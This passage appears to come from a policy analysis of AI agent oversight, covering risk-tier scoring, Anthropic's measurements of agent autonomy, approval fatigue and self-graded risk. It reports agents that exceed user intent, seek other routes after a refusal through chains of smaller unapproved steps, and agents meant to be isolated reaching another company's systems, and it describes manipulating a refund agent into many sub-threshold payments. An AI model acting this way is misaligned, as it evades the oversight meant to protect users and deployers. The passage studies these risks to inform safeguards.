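| **Autonomy** | A person approves every action | No real-time oversight | 2 |
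| **Decision scope** | One task | The whole enterprise | 1 |
| **Temporal coupling** | Isolated actions | Continuous feedback loops | 1 |
| **Action authority** | Read-only or advisory | Full authority to execute transactions | 1 |
| **System reach** | One internal system | Outside or cross-domain systems | 1 |
| **Blast radius** | One user or a small group | The whole enterprise or the public | 1 |
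| **Persistence** | No memory | Long-term memory | 2 |
| **Reversibility** | Fully reversible | Irreversible or cascading | 1 |
| **Control authority** | Works alone | Directs fleets of agents | 1 |
| **Data sensitivity** | Public data | Regulated or most valuable data | 2 |
| **Aggregation risk** | Combines no data | Combines data across sessions or draws inferences | 1 |
| **Data egress paths** | Tightly limited outputs | Several tools or external routes | 1 |

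Liu and colleagues score the payments agent 2 on three dimensions and 1 on the other nine, an average of 1.25, and put it at level 3 on Feng and colleagues' scale. An agent is in Tier 3, the highest, if any dimension scores 3 or if it works at level 5. Otherwise, it is in Tier 2 if its highest score is 2 or its average is at least 1.5. The payments agent is in Tier 2 because its highest score is 2. Liu and colleagues would give it controls such as an off switch and closer monitoring.

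The score for action authority looks wrong. A score of 1 means "read-only or advisory", but Liu and colleagues describe these agents as executing purchases and payments. If the agent has full authority to do that, it should score 3, which raises the total to 17 and the average to 1.42. This moves the agent to Tier 3, where controls include outside validation and perhaps board approval. A company could argue that an agent with a spending cap lacks "full" authority and deserves a 2, which would make the total 16 and keep the agent in Tier 2.

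The average never affects the tier. If every score is 1, the average is 1, and as soon as one score is 2 or 3, the highest score determines the tier. Liu and colleagues deliberately let the highest score decide so that eleven low scores don't hide one serious risk. But this also produces odd results. Their example decision support tool only gives advice, yet it is in Tier 3 because it handles regulated data. On their published scores, the agent that spends money is in a lower tier than the one that answers questions.

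The method also gives one grade to the whole agent, so a company that used it could end up putting strict controls on everything a Tier 3 agent does, including reading a price list. Singapore's approach would put the strict controls on the agent's payments.

### What Anthropic measured

The cost of approval steps depends on how often agents do things that need approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is a rare attempt to measure this. The company sampled 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as editing a file or sending a message, made through the service that lets other businesses build on its models. It used Claude to classify them:

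- 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.
- 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way.
- 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement.

If an agent takes 1,000 actions and a person spends ten seconds approving each one, the reviews take nearly three hours. At Anthropic's average rate, only eight of those actions would be irreversible. Reviewing just those eight for a full minute each would take eight minutes. The best practical argument for setting controls by the action is that it leaves time for careful review.

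The saving depends on sorting the actions correctly beforehand, and it would be much smaller for some agents. Nearly half of the tool calls came from software engineering, where one job can involve hundreds of file edits that a programmer can undo. If an agent pays 1,000 suppliers, its deployer would have to limit review to payments above a set amount or review a lot of them. Actions that can be reversed can also do serious harm, since revoking a stranger's access to a medical record doesn't undo the disclosure.

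Anthropic also studied its own coding agent, Claude Code. New users let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users shift from approving each step to watching the agent and interrupting it, and argues that governments shouldn't require approval of every action.

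The interruptions are weaker evidence of safety than they appear. About a third (32%) were to supply missing technical context or corrections, the most common reason, and another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. People may be interrupting more often to get better code than to prevent harm. Anthropic also sells agents, so it has a commercial interest in fewer mandatory approvals, though its view of them may still be right.

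#### The limits of one company's data

Customers of other model developers may use agents differently. The data comes from late 2025 and early 2026, before many of the incidents and product releases later in 2026. Claude classified the records, and staff could not read most of them for privacy reasons. When staff checked its classifications, they found that Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. But some customers may review actions later in ways that Anthropic can't see.

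The headline figures also don't show how many of the irreversible actions had a human involved, which would be the most useful number. The current position is fairly safe if people approved nearly all of them, but not if the 27% of actions with no apparent human involvement included most of the irreversible ones. Even 0.8% of this sample is about 8,000 actions, and the sample is a small part of what agents do.

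### People approve by habit

An approval step protects nobody if people click "yes" without thinking. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested how well 113 people with no professional software background supervised an agent. Each oversaw a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

One group had to approve or refuse every action, and it let through about 40% of the oversteps. A second group had an AI reviewer make the decisions, and the reviewer let through about 46%. A third group wrote its own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. This group let through the most, about 60%.

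The written rules failed mostly because people put off deciding what the agent could do. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then usually said yes when the agent asked. People approved 133 of the 148 oversteps that went through in this group. Participants had no real money or files at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at home. Some may also have liked actions they hadn't requested.

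Reports from users support this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity have told the US government that approval fatigue is a core weakness, and that Microsoft wants human review only for higher-impact or uncertain actions.

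IMDA recommends asking for approval less often and checking the people who give it. An organisation should explain each request in plain language, measure how quickly reviewers respond and how often they refuse, and require written reasons for high-risk approvals. These measures should help, but Yan's results are also a reason to block some actions outright. A reviewer will sometimes approve a deletion by mistake, but an agent without permission to delete still can't carry it out. The retailer should use "ask" only for actions it sometimes wants, such as large refunds, and block those it almost never wants.

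### Harmless steps can add up to harm

Controls on single actions can miss the harm done by a series of actions. If the retailer's agent can pay refunds of up to £50 without asking, a fraudster might persuade it to pay forty refunds of £49. An agent with permission to read customer records and email suppliers could also leak the records to a supplier.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, describes agents that respect every permission and still exceed what the user intended. It adds that agents tend to look for another route when someone refuses their request. A refusal may lead the agent to take several smaller steps that nobody has to approve.

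IMDA acknowledges that errors can build up from one step to the next, and recommends testing whole workflows, limiting how often an agent can use a tool and setting alerts for unusual patterns. A retailer could limit total daily refunds as well as the size of each refund. It could also block an agent that has read confidential data from sending anything outside the company. Such rules work for combinations of actions that somebody has anticipated, but less well when agents from several companies interact, because each company sees only its own part. Anthropic classified tool calls one at a time, so its figures don't show how common the problem is.

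### Self-grading invites low scores

Under a voluntary framework, the organisation that wants to use an agent also decides how risky it is. A high score means delay and expense, so a project manager has a reason to interpret each question generously. Liu and colleagues gave the payments agent a 1 with nothing to gain from it, so generous scoring can easily happen even without a motive. They list subjective scoring as one of their method's main limits. Their rule that one high score decides the tier may increase the temptation, since a company needs to lower only one score.

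A deployer has some reason to be honest when it would bear the loss itself. Dayos, for example, kept its agent away from its own live systems without a regulator telling it to. The reason to be honest is much weaker when the harm falls on a customer, a job applicant or a stranger.

Outside checks are the obvious remedy. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", in which an independent body would certify the level at which an agent works. In October 2026 IMDA announced an accreditation scheme for companies that test AI (AsiaOne, *No single safeguard is sufficient*, 2026). It also released a starter kit for testing agents, which covers the tools they use, the data they reach and the decisions they make (Chee, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*, 2026). Accreditation should make it easier to find a competent tester, but while the framework is voluntary, a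 company with a risky agent can choose not to hire one. Large customers or insurers could change that by demanding test results before signing a contract.

### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

Some researchers think no controls are enough at the top of the scale. In a 2025 paper that Anthropic cites, Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers should not build fully autonomous agents, because risk rises with autonomy. The weaknesses of approval steps support this view, since an agent that no longer needs people also loses whatever protection they provide. The July break-ins also support it, because hundreds of agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate reached another company's systems. A ban would also be harder to evade through careful scoring than a tier that depends on twelve judgements.

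The first difficulty is deciding what to ban. *Defining AI Agents* includes a scale on which a fully autonomous system can perform all tasks without oversight or control. It notes that no such agents are in operation yet, so banning them would change nothing today. But Liu and colleagues place most self-directed agents at level 5, including some that resolve customer service tickets on their own. Banning those would include products that do fairly ordinary work.

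Autonomy is also only part of the danger. An agent whose only tool is a calculator can run unsupervised for a year without hurting anyone, while one that asks before most steps can still do great damage if a person carelessly approves a single action. Utah's plan for prescription renewals lets doctors reduce their oversight in stages, and only for named drugs, which would make little sense if autonomy were unacceptable in itself.

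A narrower rule would fit Singapore's approach better. It would require approval only where an agent's mistake would be both serious and impossible to undo. The retailer's agent could still pay a £20 refund at midnight, but it could not empty the company's bank account without approval. Anthropic found few kinds of activity that combined high risk with high autonomy, so this rule would have disrupted little of what its customers' agents were doing in early 2026. Anthropic expects such uses to become more common, and the rule would then disrupt more of their work but also become more important.
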